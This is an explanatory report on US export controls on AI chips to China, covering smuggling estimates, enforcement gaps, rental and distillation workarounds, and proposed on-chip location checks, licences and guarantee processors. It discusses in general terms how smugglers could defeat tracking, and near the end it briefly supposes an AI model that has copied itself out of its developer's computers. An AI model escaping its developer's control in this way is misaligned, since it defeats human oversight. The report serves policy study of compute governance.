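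The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs the controls, has reversed course on other rules too. In January 2025 it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system. It announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule and formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's briefing. BIS also wrote a rule extending some controls to the affiliates of listed companies, but its *One Year Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2025) suspended that rule for a year.

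The biggest reversal began in December 2025, when President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H200, which does arithmetic as fast as the H100 but has more memory. A month later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips of that class. It limited total shipments of a chip to China to half of what American customers had received. It also required an independent American laboratory to test samples from each shipment and the buyer to screen anyone who would use the chips remotely.

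Between December 2025 and May 2026 the department approved 879,000 chips from Nvidia and its competitor AMD, out of more than 3.4 million that companies had asked to ship. These figures come from a congressional committee, as reported in *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. About 31 per cent of the approved chips were for Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and BYD, all on a Pentagon list of companies with alleged military backing.

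Few of the approved chips reached the mainland. In July the head of BIS, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that H200 exports to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). In August Beijing started letting some of the chips in under its own import licences, but companies had to keep most of their allowance outside the mainland, according to James's *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (2026). By November Nvidia had stopped shipping H200s, and about 600,000 were in Hong Kong because Beijing had withheld approval for large-scale imports, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

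Those last figures are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. The company reported $2.4 billion in licensed sales to China for the quarter ending 25 October. At about $25,000 a chip, that is fewer than 100,000 chips. Either Nvidia had not yet sold most of the stock in Hong Kong or one of the numbers is wrong.

For much of 2026, the Chinese government did more than the American government to keep licensed H200s out of Chinese data centres. Using China's chip supply that year to measure how well American controls work would therefore overstate their effect, because Beijing also limited the supply.

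### Estimating the leak

Every estimate of how many chips are smuggled into China starts from detected cases and adds a guess about the rest. Epoch AI's estimate is the most detailed. It uses a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input, calculates the total, and repeats this many times to produce a range of answers. Every smuggled chip has to leave the legal supply chain and then reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips twice, once from evidence of diversion and once from evidence of resale.

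The diversion estimate starts from indictments and press investigations covering 2024 and 2025. Together they describe nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents of diverted or missing chips. Two cases account for about nine tenths of that total:

- **Supermicro.** American prosecutors accuse employees of this server maker of diverting Nvidia servers worth $2.5 billion to a front company, from which brokers allegedly sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI puts the case at about 141,000 H100-equivalents. The prosecutors explicitly trace only $510 million worth of servers to China, all from April and May 2025.
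- **Megaspeed.** This Singaporean cloud company imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's own inventory found only about 86,000 at its sites. The missing 50,000 are mostly of a newer, faster type, and Epoch AI counts them as about 111,000 H100-equivalents. Nobody has shown publicly where they are.

Because both cases are uncertain, Epoch AI assumes in its simulation that between half and all of the Supermicro servers reached China, and its range for Megaspeed starts at zero. It then adjusts for undetected cases, with a central assumption that investigators and reporters have noticed about 25 per cent of all diversion. That figure is based partly on studies of how often tax evasion and corporate fraud are detected.

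The assumed detection rate matters more than anything else in the model. The median estimate for diversion is 530,000 H100-equivalents, which at a 25 per cent detection rate implies that about 130,000 of the known chips really arrived. The same number of known chips would imply a total of 1.3 million if the detection rate were 10 per cent, and about 165,000 if it were 80 per cent. Epoch AI considers that whole range plausible and says the evidence doesn't allow a confident choice within it.

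The resale estimate multiplies the number of dealers in China by the number of chips each one sells. For 2024, Epoch AI assumed 38 to 150 dealers and 204 to 12,000 chips per dealer. The midpoints on a logarithmic scale are about 75 dealers and 1,600 chips each, or 120,000 chips a year. Epoch AI raised the result slightly because some buyers arrange smuggling without a dealer. For both years together, the resale estimate has a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents.

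The headline figure of 660,000 is the average of the diversion and resale estimates, with a 90 per cent interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That interval is probably too narrow. The diversion estimate alone ranged from 180,000 to 1.6 million, and the resale estimate from 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging narrows the range, as Epoch AI acknowledges, but the narrowing is justified only to the extent that the errors in the two estimates are independent. Some of the same brokers appear in both sets of evidence, and the chips that journalists saw on sale in China may include some that Supermicro's employees allegedly diverted. A range of 180,000 to 2.3 million would be safer.

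The shares Epoch AI reports are consistent with each other. It describes the 300,000 documented chips as about a quarter of what China had made itself or imported legally, which implies a legal supply of about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. Adding 660,000 smuggled ones gives a total of just under 1.9 million, of which 35 per cent were smuggled, in line with Epoch AI's "roughly a third". The smuggled share would be 19 per cent at the bottom of the interval and 57 per cent at the top.

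### Other counts

The main earlier estimate comes from *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), written for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington. It estimates that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, within a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and that they supplied between 1 and 40 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year, with a median of 10 per cent. Epoch AI's much larger estimate of the share covers a later period. Epoch AI estimates that smuggling, measured in H100-equivalents, tripled from 2024 to 2025, partly because the American ban on the H20 pushed buyers towards smugglers and partly because the smugglers switched to faster chips.

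A third estimate, by an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, was 452,000 H100-equivalents for the two years. The three estimates are not fully independent, because ChinaTalk's builds on the CNAS figure for 2024, and Epoch AI's uses CNAS's method for the resale side and some of its inputs. If CNAS misjudged how much a typical dealer sells, all three are wrong in the same direction.

In a rough check of their own, Grunewald and Fist searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of about 100,000 H100s as of December 2024, but Grunewald and Fist consider this data patchy and probably unreliable, since sellers lose nothing by exaggerating.

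C4ADS (2026), a research group that works from public records, searched six months of Chinese government records and found universities and research institutes buying at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips for $1.7 million. The purchases were usually part of much larger contracts and made through companies with no credentials as suppliers. In trade data for 2023 to 2025, it found 50 shipments, worth about $13.4 million, that went through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China. These sums are far smaller than those in the Supermicro case, but they cover only what C4ADS could document, and it says they almost certainly understate the trade. The study is better evidence of who buys than of how much they buy. Most of the institutions had ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry, the customers the controls are meant to stop.

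### Who enforces the rules

BIS has few resources for enforcing the controls. According to Grunewald and Fist, its budget was $191 million in 2025. It had six export control officers for all of East, South and South-East Asia and, as of May 2024, reportedly two staff members who spoke Mandarin. Chinese law and an agreement between the two governments limit what it can investigate inside China, where selling controlled chips is legal. Smugglers' likely profits from three reported cases were more than twice what BIS spends on enforcement in a year.

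American chip companies could find out much more than BIS can about where their products go, but the law gives them little reason to. Exporters face criminal penalties only for wilful violations, and BIS has reportedly been reluctant to impose civil penalties on companies that merely failed to ask where their chips were going. Bills before Congress, including the Chip Security Act, would use location verification to make it harder for companies to remain unaware of their chips' location.

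The Megaspeed case suggests that more investigators would not be enough. *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (Tang, 2026) gives the official chronology. The Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025. In June 2025 Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed, and American agents inspected the company with police in Singapore. The Justice Department then took over. Seventeen months later it was still promising to prosecute "any criminal conduct that may have occurred".

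In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. Trump suggested that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. Somebody had detected the problem, so the weak link in the chain of probabilities was acting on it. The same officials were also responsible for approving sales. Three people with knowledge of the matter told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve H200 licences faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

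### Renting chips abroad

A Chinese company that could not import a chip could often rent time on one in another country. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains that since November 2023 exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to a Chinese-owned company anywhere in the world. But Chinese customers could generally use data centres owned by non-Chinese companies, subject to some restrictions on who they were and what they did there. Epoch AI leaves rented chips out of its estimates, so its total for China understates how much compute Chinese developers could use.

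Megaspeed rents out computing power to Chinese companies from data centres in South-East Asia, and it makes little difference to a Chinese developer whether the chips are there or in China. Investigators have concentrated on the 50,000 chips that seem to be missing, but some of the 86,000 that Nvidia did find may have been training Chinese models, quite possibly legally.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) tried to close this gap with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, days after Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, resigned following scrutiny of ties to a former head of Megaspeed. The bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) credits the text to the Treasury and the National Security Council. The rule's stated purpose is closer to containment than that of any measure before it. Officials said they wanted to make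 it harder for companies from countries of concern to use American chips "to train advanced SI models" (quoted in Johnson, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, 2026). SI, short for "super intelligence", is the administration's name for AI.

Under the new rule, an exporter needs a licence if it knows its chips will go into a data centre that provides significant compute to companies based in China or other countries under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's operations per second multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence. Most sales of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also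 need a licence, because officials think diversion is especially likely there.

The limit is low enough to cover the training of a leading model, which takes at least 10,000 chips. To stay under it, a developer would have to split the chips among at least fourteen data centres, and BIS might still count them together, because the limit also applies to data centres with digital links that let them work as a unit. Hiding the customer is a more promising way round the rule, since the exporter needs a licence only if it knows who the chips will serve. It is much too early to say how well the rule works.

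### Copying instead of training

Distillation is another way around chip limits. The developer still needs chips but skips much of the expensive trial and error that went into the original model, and export controls on hardware do nothing to stop distillation.

In September 2026 three American security agencies issued an advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of distilling American models on an "industrial" scale, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. Distillation is common in the industry and not illegal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

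People disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models catch up with American ones. In a November 2026 Reuters article, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, an unnamed American official said Washington regards it as the main reason Chinese models have closed some of the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Each side has an interest in its answer. If distillation is the main reason, chip controls look more successful, because the Chinese models owe their quality to American ones. If it isn't, Chinese companies have found ways to do more with fewer chips.

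Neither side has published evidence that could settle how much of Chinese models' progress comes from distillation. One test would be whether those models start falling further behind within a few months after American companies block the accounts involved. They should if distillation explains most of their progress. If they kept pace, other explanations would be more plausible.

### Whether the controls slowed Chinese AI

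There is good evidence that Chinese companies wanted far more chips than they could get. Exporters sought licences for 3.4 million chips in six months, nearly twice China's estimated stock at the end of 2025. Applications probably exaggerate demand, because sellers who expect cuts have reason to ask for too many, and two sellers may be trying to supply the same customer. Even if real demand was half as large, meeting it would have almost doubled the stock.

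Chinese developers also preferred American chips when they could get them. Grunewald and Fist looked at 22 notable models that Chinese developers had built without foreign partners by 2025 and found that only two had been trained on Chinese chips. Even some of the chips counted as Chinese were made by the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, which had produced part of Huawei's supply.

The evidence from prices is more mixed. If the controls had made chips very scarce, smuggled ones should have been very expensive. Grunewald and Fist found that in 2024 they did not cost much more than chips bought legally in the United States and arrived within weeks. Epoch AI thinks resale prices could be 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price, and one order of servers containing 2,400 H100s was for $120 million, or $50,000 a chip. A buyer with a fixed budget who has to pay double gets half as many chips, which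 is a real handicap but much less restrictive than a ban.

The most important question about the controls is whether they have made Chinese models worse than they would otherwise be. As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese, and they are some months behind the strongest American models. Whether that gap is large or small depends on the gap one would expect from the difference in compute. The national shares that Gomes cites imply a five-to-one ratio of American to Chinese compute. Epoch AI's newer figures imply that China had only about 8 per cent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, which would make the ratio about nine to one.

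The formula for the delay from a cap on compute converts these ratios into lags. If the halving time is between 2.9 months (MIRI's median) and 7.6 months (Epoch AI's older estimate), a five-to-one disadvantage means a lag of 7 to 18 months, and a nine-to-one disadvantage means 9 to 24 months. The real lag seems to be near the bottom of these ranges or below them. That is roughly what one would expect if Chinese developers also had rented chips and distilled data, but it could equally mean that they use their chips more efficiently or that national totals are a poor guide to what one company can train.

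The same formula gives a rough estimate of the effect different export rules would have had. The table starts from Epoch AI's median estimate for the end of 2025. It assumes that Chinese training runs grow in proportion to the national stock and counts every licensed chip as one H100-equivalent.

| China's supply of chips | Million H100-equivalents | When Chinese developers would reach a given level |
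|---|---|---|
| With no smuggling | 1.2 | 2 to 5 months later |
| Epoch AI's median | 1.9 | (baseline) |
| With every chip licensed by May 2026 added | 2.7 | 2 to 4 months earlier |
| With every chip that exporters asked to ship added | 5.3 | 4 to 11 months earlier |

The assumptions are crude. The calculation ignores the chips researchers need for experiments, and a shortage of those would also slow the discovery of better methods. But the order of magnitude is informative. Stopping all smuggling, which no government has come close to doing, would have gained a few months. Refusing every licence instead of granting every one would have gained somewhat more, up to almost a year.

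### Buying time or speeding up substitution

Supporters of the controls can cite all this as evidence that the controls delayed China's AI progress. Chinese companies are short of chips, pay inflated prices for smuggled ones, and remain behind in AI. A lead of several months might be decisive if AI progress is about to accelerate, and having fewer chips leaves China with less computing power for military purposes and for automating AI research.

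Critics think the controls gave China a reason to stop depending on American chips. They can point to 2026, when Chinese companies wanted H200s and Washington was willing to sell them, but the Chinese government kept most of them out to favour domestic suppliers. James concluded in August that the offer had come too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips already dominated the market. After the H20 ban of 2025 and its reversal three months later, no Chinese company could safely plan a data centre around a chip that needed an American licence. On this view, the controls gained a few months and gave Chinese chipmakers a guaranteed market at home.

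China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022, so it would eventually have tried to replace Nvidia even without the controls. The controls also made substitution harder in one respect, because they covered chipmaking machines. China's progress by the end of 2025 is uncertain. It had legally obtained 1.2 million H100-equivalents, of which about 1 million were domestic chips and legal imports other than H20s. Chinese factories had therefore supplied less than 1 million, and possibly much less.

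The dispute is hard to settle because nobody knows what China would have done without the controls. The first broad chip controls came in October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when there was hardly any competition to build leading chatbots. Comparing the years before and after does not help, because there is no earlier trend to extend. The policy also kept changing, and chips bought in one year train models in the next. A Chinese model released in 2025 may therefore reflect the rules of 2023, the loophole of 2024 and chips its developer had stockpiled before either.

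The H20 ban of April to July 2025 was the closest thing to an experiment. The Financial Times reported that smugglers moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips in those months, and grey-market demand seemed to drop when Washington lifted the ban. This suggests that buyers switch between legal and smuggled chips fairly quickly, so a stricter rule cuts supply by less than the number of chips it forbids. But China restricted H20 imports soon afterwards, which ended the experiment, and Epoch AI could not tell whether smuggling recovered.

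Both readings may be right at different times. Controls can slow a country down for three years and still leave it with a stronger chip industry in ten. Whether that outcome is good overall depends on when the most dangerous or most useful AI systems arrive, which the record of export controls can't show.

### What carries over to containment

Smuggled chips make up one third of the chips China has. The controls' effectiveness cannot be calculated from this share alone, because it also depends on how many more chips China would have bought without them. If China would have bought several million more, the controls stopped most of the sales they were meant to stop, despite widespread smuggling.

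Enforcement would also be different under an international agreement. American officials have had to police a trade that is legal at its destination, where they have no right to investigate. If China had its own reasons to limit AI development, its police and customs officers could go after the dealers directly. Beijing has held back H200s that its own companies wanted, which suggests that a government can restrict imports quite effectively when it chooses to. The American record is therefore probably a fair guide to how well one country can impose controls on another, but it probably understates how well controls would work if both countries supported them.

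An export control that lets some chips through can still slow a rival state, but one meant to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model must let far fewer through. If each leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, the 660,000 H100-equivalents that were probably smuggled into China would be enough for 6 to 66 such projects. However, those chips are scattered among many owners, who would have to pool them, and that would give investigators another chance to notice.

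The export record gives almost no reason to expect that controls would stop a danger that needs only a few chips, such as a stolen model or one that has copied itself out of its developer's computers. The 56 chips that C4ADS traced to Chinese universities are negligible in any estimate of national computing power, but they would be enough to run several copies of a large model.

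## Engineering tests of chip tracking and controls built into chips

American export controls are hard to enforce after a chip is sold. BIS has to send someone to check whether a chip sold to Malaysia is still there, and it has six officers for most of Asia. Engineers have proposed building some of this enforcement into the chips. A chip could have features that verify its location, count the operations it performs, or disable it when its licence expires. Engineers have tested location checks on real hardware, but operation counters and expiring licences exist mostly as designs.

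### How a chip can prove where it is

Ping-based location verification relies on the fact that no signal travels faster than light. It needs trusted computers at known places, called landmark servers, and a chip that holds a secret key. A check has four steps:

1. The landmark server sends the chip a random number and starts a timer.
2. The chip signs the number with its key and sends the signature back.
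3. The server stops the timer and checks that the signature belongs to the right chip.
4. The server multiplies the elapsed time by the speed of light and halves the result. The chip cannot be further away than that.

The number is random, so the owner cannot prepare the answer in advance. Nvidia already fuses suitable keys into its H100 chips at the factory, as part of security features for cloud computing.

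Suppose an exporter has a licence to send a chip to Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark server stands near the data centre. Shenzhen is about 2,500 km away, so a signal's 5,000 km round trip would take about 17 milliseconds (ms) at the speed of light, or about 25 ms through optical fibre, where light is a third slower. If the reply arrives in 5 ms, the chip is within 750 km of the server and cannot be in Shenzhen. A reply that takes 20 ms could not have come from Shenzhen over ordinary fibre, but it might have come over a radio link, so a regulator who wants proof should use the 17 ms limit.

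A quick reply to a ping can confirm that a chip is where it should be, but a slow reply cannot show that it is somewhere else. Delays make a chip look further away than it is, never nearer. A chip in the same building as the server may take 40 ms to answer because the network is congested, the data take a roundabout route or the chip is busy. The owner can also add a delay on purpose.

Forwarding the messages doesn't help a smuggler either. A computer in Kuala Lumpur could pass the server's number on to a chip in Shenzhen, but the answer would still take 17 ms to get back. Satellite positioning is weaker because, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, its signals don't get through the walls of data centres and are easy to fake.

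Pings are less useful near a border. A ping can prove that a chip is within 100 km of a server only if the reply arrives within 0.67 ms, including the time the chip takes to sign it. An engineer quoted in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes an alternative in which systems sold together keep checking that the others are still there. A thief would then have to move the whole group. This method reveals less about the customer, but it can't show which country the group is in.

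### Trials and costs

The basic method works on real chips. Transformer reports a successful demonstration on H100s, using Google cloud servers as landmarks. The method could also cover many chips already in use. James Petrie, a chip security researcher who used to write firmware at Intel, told AI Frontiers for *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Nvidia would have little work to do, because the communications hardware is already there and a firmware update would be enough.

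Nvidia itself began the largest deployment of chip tracking. On 30 November 2026, days before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, answered questions in Congress, the company announced stricter checks on how customers use its products. Newer cloud companies outside the United States now have to use Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software to show where their chips are, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026). *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that the software combines server data with communication delays and covers more than 100,000 chips. That is far more chips than a laboratory could test, but few compared with the 879,000 that American officials approved for China in six months. The coverage figure does not show how many missing chips the software would find.

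Location verification looks cheap. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million over several years. A later IAPS estimate, reported by Transformer, was 100 to 500 landmark servers at about $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is less than 7 per cent of BIS's 2025 budget. These estimates cover the technical system but not the work of investigating chips that don't respond.

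That is one reason to combine pings with inspections, as Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) recommended in September 2026. Their report *Tracking AI Chips* compares methods by verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. It rates pings as more robust than other ways of locating a chip remotely, inventory software, video inspections, and schemes in which owners post chips to an inspector. Physical inspections also did well, but they cost more and are harder to scale up. CSET therefore favours pings for routine checks and inspectors for following up leads.

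CSET calls the cost of tracking "feasible but non-trivial", a less optimistic view than the early estimates from IAPS. It expects tracking to produce leads and make smuggling more expensive, but warns of significant shortcomings that limit the method's net value and that the debate has largely neglected. One problem is that chips are resold, so CSET wants a single body to know where each chip is supposed to be, however many times it changes hands. It also wants an independent organisation to run the servers. Fleet Intelligence doesn't meet this second condition, because Nvidia would be checking on its own customers.

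### When the owner is a smuggler

The trials show that a chip can prove its location if the owner cooperates. But a smuggler can block the server's messages or never connect the chip to the internet. The firmware update has the same weakness, since nobody can force it onto a chip that is already in a Chinese data centre.

A chip's failure to answer is still useful information if someone acts on it quickly. Suppose a front company orders 2,000 chips a month and sends them all to China. If nobody notices for a year, the company gets 24,000 chips. If the chips fail to answer from the start and the exporter stops selling after two months, the company gets 4,000. The smugglers can set up another company, but that takes time and money. Tracking would have made less difference in the Megaspeed case, where American officials were already suspicious but slow to act.

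Honest owners' chips will also sometimes fail to respond to checks. Suppose that a million chips abroad are tracked, and that smugglers have taken 2 per cent of them, none of which respond. If repairs or network faults stop 3 per cent of the remaining chips from responding, 49,400 chips will be unresponsive, and only 40 per cent of them will have been smuggled. If 10 per cent of the remaining chips fail to respond, the smuggled share drops to 17 per cent. Inspectors therefore could not treat a missed check as proof of smuggling, though they could inspect many chips in one visit because large batches go to the same buildings.

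A more sophisticated smuggler could forge the replies. Tee and Happel point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip may be able to extract its key. The smuggler could then send the chip to Shenzhen and leave the key on a cheap computer in Kuala Lumpur, which would answer every ping on time. One such computer could answer for thousands of chips, and only an on-site inspection would reveal that they were gone.

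Whether smuggling remains profitable depends on how much it costs to extract a chip's key. At the mark-ups Epoch AI estimates, a smuggled H100 sold for $50,000 would bring in roughly $17,000 to $25,000 more than it cost. Extraction at $2,000 a chip would therefore have little effect on the trade, but a cost of $30,000 would exceed the profit and end it.

As a remedy, Tee and Happel (2026) proposed recognising a chip by its physical peculiarities instead of its key. No two chips are manufactured exactly alike, and suitable measurements can detect the differences. Their prototype re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy in tests they describe as small-scale. A method that makes no mistakes on 30 chips, for example, could still have a true error rate of nearly 10 per cent (at 95 per cent confidence), and ruling out a rate above 1 per cent takes about 300 chips without a mistake.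 An error rate of 1 per cent would mean 10,000 mistakes each time a network checked a million chips.

Recognising real chips is also easier than rejecting fakes. A smuggler could measure a chip before shipping it and try to build something that imitates it. Testing fingerprinting against smugglers would mean paying a skilled team to try this, then reporting how often they succeeded and what it cost them.

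Location checks don't reveal who is using a chip. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that might be serving an American company's customers or belong to a training cluster run by an intermediary with ties to China. A ping would give the same result in both cases. The chips in South-East Asia that Megaspeed rents to Chinese companies would also pass a location check.

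### Meters, licences and guarantee processors

Stronger mechanisms would control what a chip does, wherever it is. In April 2026, Samar Ansari of the University of Chester sorted 20 mechanisms by readiness in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Ansari based the ratings on published research rather than new tests, and took the more cautious view where sources disagreed.

**Usage metering** means counting the operations a chip performs, so that a regulator could notice an undeclared training run. An H100 already counts its operations to help programmers find faults. Using those counters would be the cheapest option, but people can access them through the firmware, and they were not designed to stop an owner from falsifying the total. Ansari considers this the weakest design against an adversary. A dedicated meter would be harder to cheat but would have to be built into a new chip.

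**Licences that expire** would require a chip's owner to renew permission regularly to keep using it. Petrie has worked out the most detailed design, in which thousands of small security blocks spread across the chip each control a circuit the chip needs. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and only a new, cryptographically signed licence can top it up. When the allowance runs out, the block causes faults that make the chip useless. An attacker would have to defeat a great many blocks.

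The blocks would take up little room. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 of them would use 0.5 per cent of the 80 billion transistors on an H100. Ansari suspects that this estimate is too low, because protection against attackers who measure the chip's power use or disturb its voltage takes extra circuitry. Even blocks three times as large would use only 1.5 per cent, so space is probably a smaller obstacle than designing and testing them. RAND researchers have described a milder scheme that would slow a chip to 1 per cent of its normal performance when the licence expired. Intel has sold a product that switches processor features on and off in a similar way, which suggests that the commercial side is manageable.

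In an emergency, officials could shut chips down by refusing to renew their licences, but each chip would keep running until its current licence expired. If licences last 30 days and renewals are spread evenly over the month, chips would stop after 15 days on average, and some would run for the full 30. Licences that last an hour would stop every chip within the hour, but any breakdown at the licensing authority lasting more than an hour would also shut down every compliant data centre.

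A related proposal, region locking, would disable any chip whose location cannot be verified. In the example of a million chips, disabling chips after one missed ping would shut down 29,400 whose owners had done nothing wrong. A grace period would avoid most of those shutdowns, but it would also give smugglers time to use the chips.

**FlexHEG**, short for flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, is the most ambitious of these designs. It puts a guarantee processor between the AI chip and the outside world and seals both in a protective enclosure. All instructions and data pass through this second processor, which can count operations, record which data a developer used for training, and block work that breaks a rule. If someone tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secrets and can blow fuses that permanently disable the chip.

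A single enclosure is easier to protect than thousands of exposed blocks, but an attacker who gets through it defeats the whole system. Nobody has published a figure for how much the extra processor would slow the AI chip. The designers are confident that some version is feasible, but they say that early versions may have to compromise on security and that a high standard of physical protection could take several years to achieve.

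| Mechanism | Readiness in April 2026, according to Ansari | Chips already sold |
|---|---|---|
| Location checks by ping | Software version near-term; tamper-resistant hardware still needs research | A firmware update could add the software version, if the owner installs it |
| Usage metering | Needs research and development | Existing counters could serve, but owners could tamper with them |
| Licences enforced by hardware | Needs research and development | They lack the security blocks, so they would keep working without a licence |
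| FlexHEG | Needs research and development | They have neither the guarantee processor nor the enclosure |
| Limits on data links between chips | Speculative | They would keep their fast links |

The limits in the last row would stop owners from joining approved groups of chips into clusters large enough to train a leading model. They are already becoming less useful because distributed training now needs only about a hundredth of the bandwidth it once did.

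Chips already sold are a serious gap in on-chip controls because new hardware takes so long to develop and deploy. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip companies would need 18 months to 4 years to develop chips with these controls, and that it would take another 4 years for enough of them to come into use. A programme that began in 2026 would therefore finish between late 2031 and 2034. If the world's AI computing power keeps growing 2.5-fold a year, the computing power of uncontrolled chips will have reached 4 times today's total by the time the first controlled chips appear on the fastest schedule, or 39 times on the slowest. Four years later, those old chips would make up less than 3 per cent of all AI computing power, but better algorithms would let their owners do more with them.

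How secure the controls have to be depends on the attacker. Ansari distinguishes three levels:

- **Companies trying to avoid rules** would mostly look for weaknesses in software. Signed firmware and similar existing protections can deal with many of these.
- **Well-funded groups outside government** could buy equipment that works out a key from a chip's power use, or disturbs the voltage at the moment when the chip checks its licence.
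- **States** have laboratories that can open a chip and rewire it with a beam of ions. This is slow work on one chip at a time, so a state could hardly do it to the thousands of chips that a large training run takes. It would do better to get a hidden weakness into the design or the factory, which would affect every chip.

Chinese smuggling brokers probably belong to the first two groups, but some of their customers have ties to the defence industry and might get help from the third. Ansari argues that a control doesn't have to be unbreakable. It is enough for cheating to cost companies and private groups more than complying, while tampering by states should leave traces that an inspector can find.

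That argument works for attacks on individual chips, but much less well for software flaws, because one flaw can compromise every chip of the same model. Intel's SGX, a protected area inside ordinary processors, is a discouraging precedent because researchers broke into it repeatedly with different techniques. The protections on the H100 have a more basic limit, since Nvidia designed them to keep cloud customers apart and not to withstand physical tampering by the chip's owner.

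Engineers have tested pings on real chips, though it is debatable how well the results would carry over to smugglers. For stronger mechanisms such as hardware licences and FlexHEG, Ansari's survey found designs and estimates but no working prototype that anyone could attack. Software that recognises AI training from a data centre's activity reached 95 per cent accuracy in one set of tests, but the users in those tests weren't trying to disguise their work.

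### The Chip Security Act

Congress has been considering making some form of chip tracking compulsory. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the U.S. Senate's *Chip Security Act* (2025) in May 2025, and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced the House version. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* (2025) would also have required exporters to tell BIS if they received credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to a different user or showed signs of tampering. This would have made it harder for companies to ignore warnings, but would not by itself have made them look for any.

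The tracking requirement has become looser since then. It first required exported chips to have location verification within 180 days of the law's enactment. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an amendment from that July, extended the deadline to one year. It also changed "outfitted with" to "secured by", which makes it easier for measures outside the chip to count.

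The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version of the Chip Security Act in March 2026. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes its definition of a "chip security mechanism", which can be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure such as a periodic audit at the customer's site. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the main options as inspections, statements by companies and pings. These differ greatly in reliability. For example, a front company could satisfy a requirement for statements by lying.

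Rehman, a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, rightly points out that "periodic" audits need not be unannounced, and that a customer who knows the date can borrow chips for the day or move incriminating equipment out. Nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for this reason. The committee's text also covers only techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the day the law takes effect, which seems to exclude fingerprinting and FlexHEG unless the government adds them later. The bill as introduced did direct the Commerce Department to consider further mechanisms within a year.

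The Chip Security Act would help officials find diverted chips but would give them no means of turning those chips off. The Center for AI Safety's defence of the bill, also titled *The Chip Security Act*, quotes a clause under which the law may not be read as requiring mechanisms that hinder a chip's functioning, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The Center says that the bill forbids such mechanisms, but the quoted clause establishes only that the bill does not require them.

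The chip industry has objected on several grounds. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". In 2025 it and another industry group had asked for a technical review before any law was passed. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Congress’ Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* argues that compulsory location features would give hackers another way in. Another concern is that foreign customers who distrust American tracking will buy from Huawei instead.

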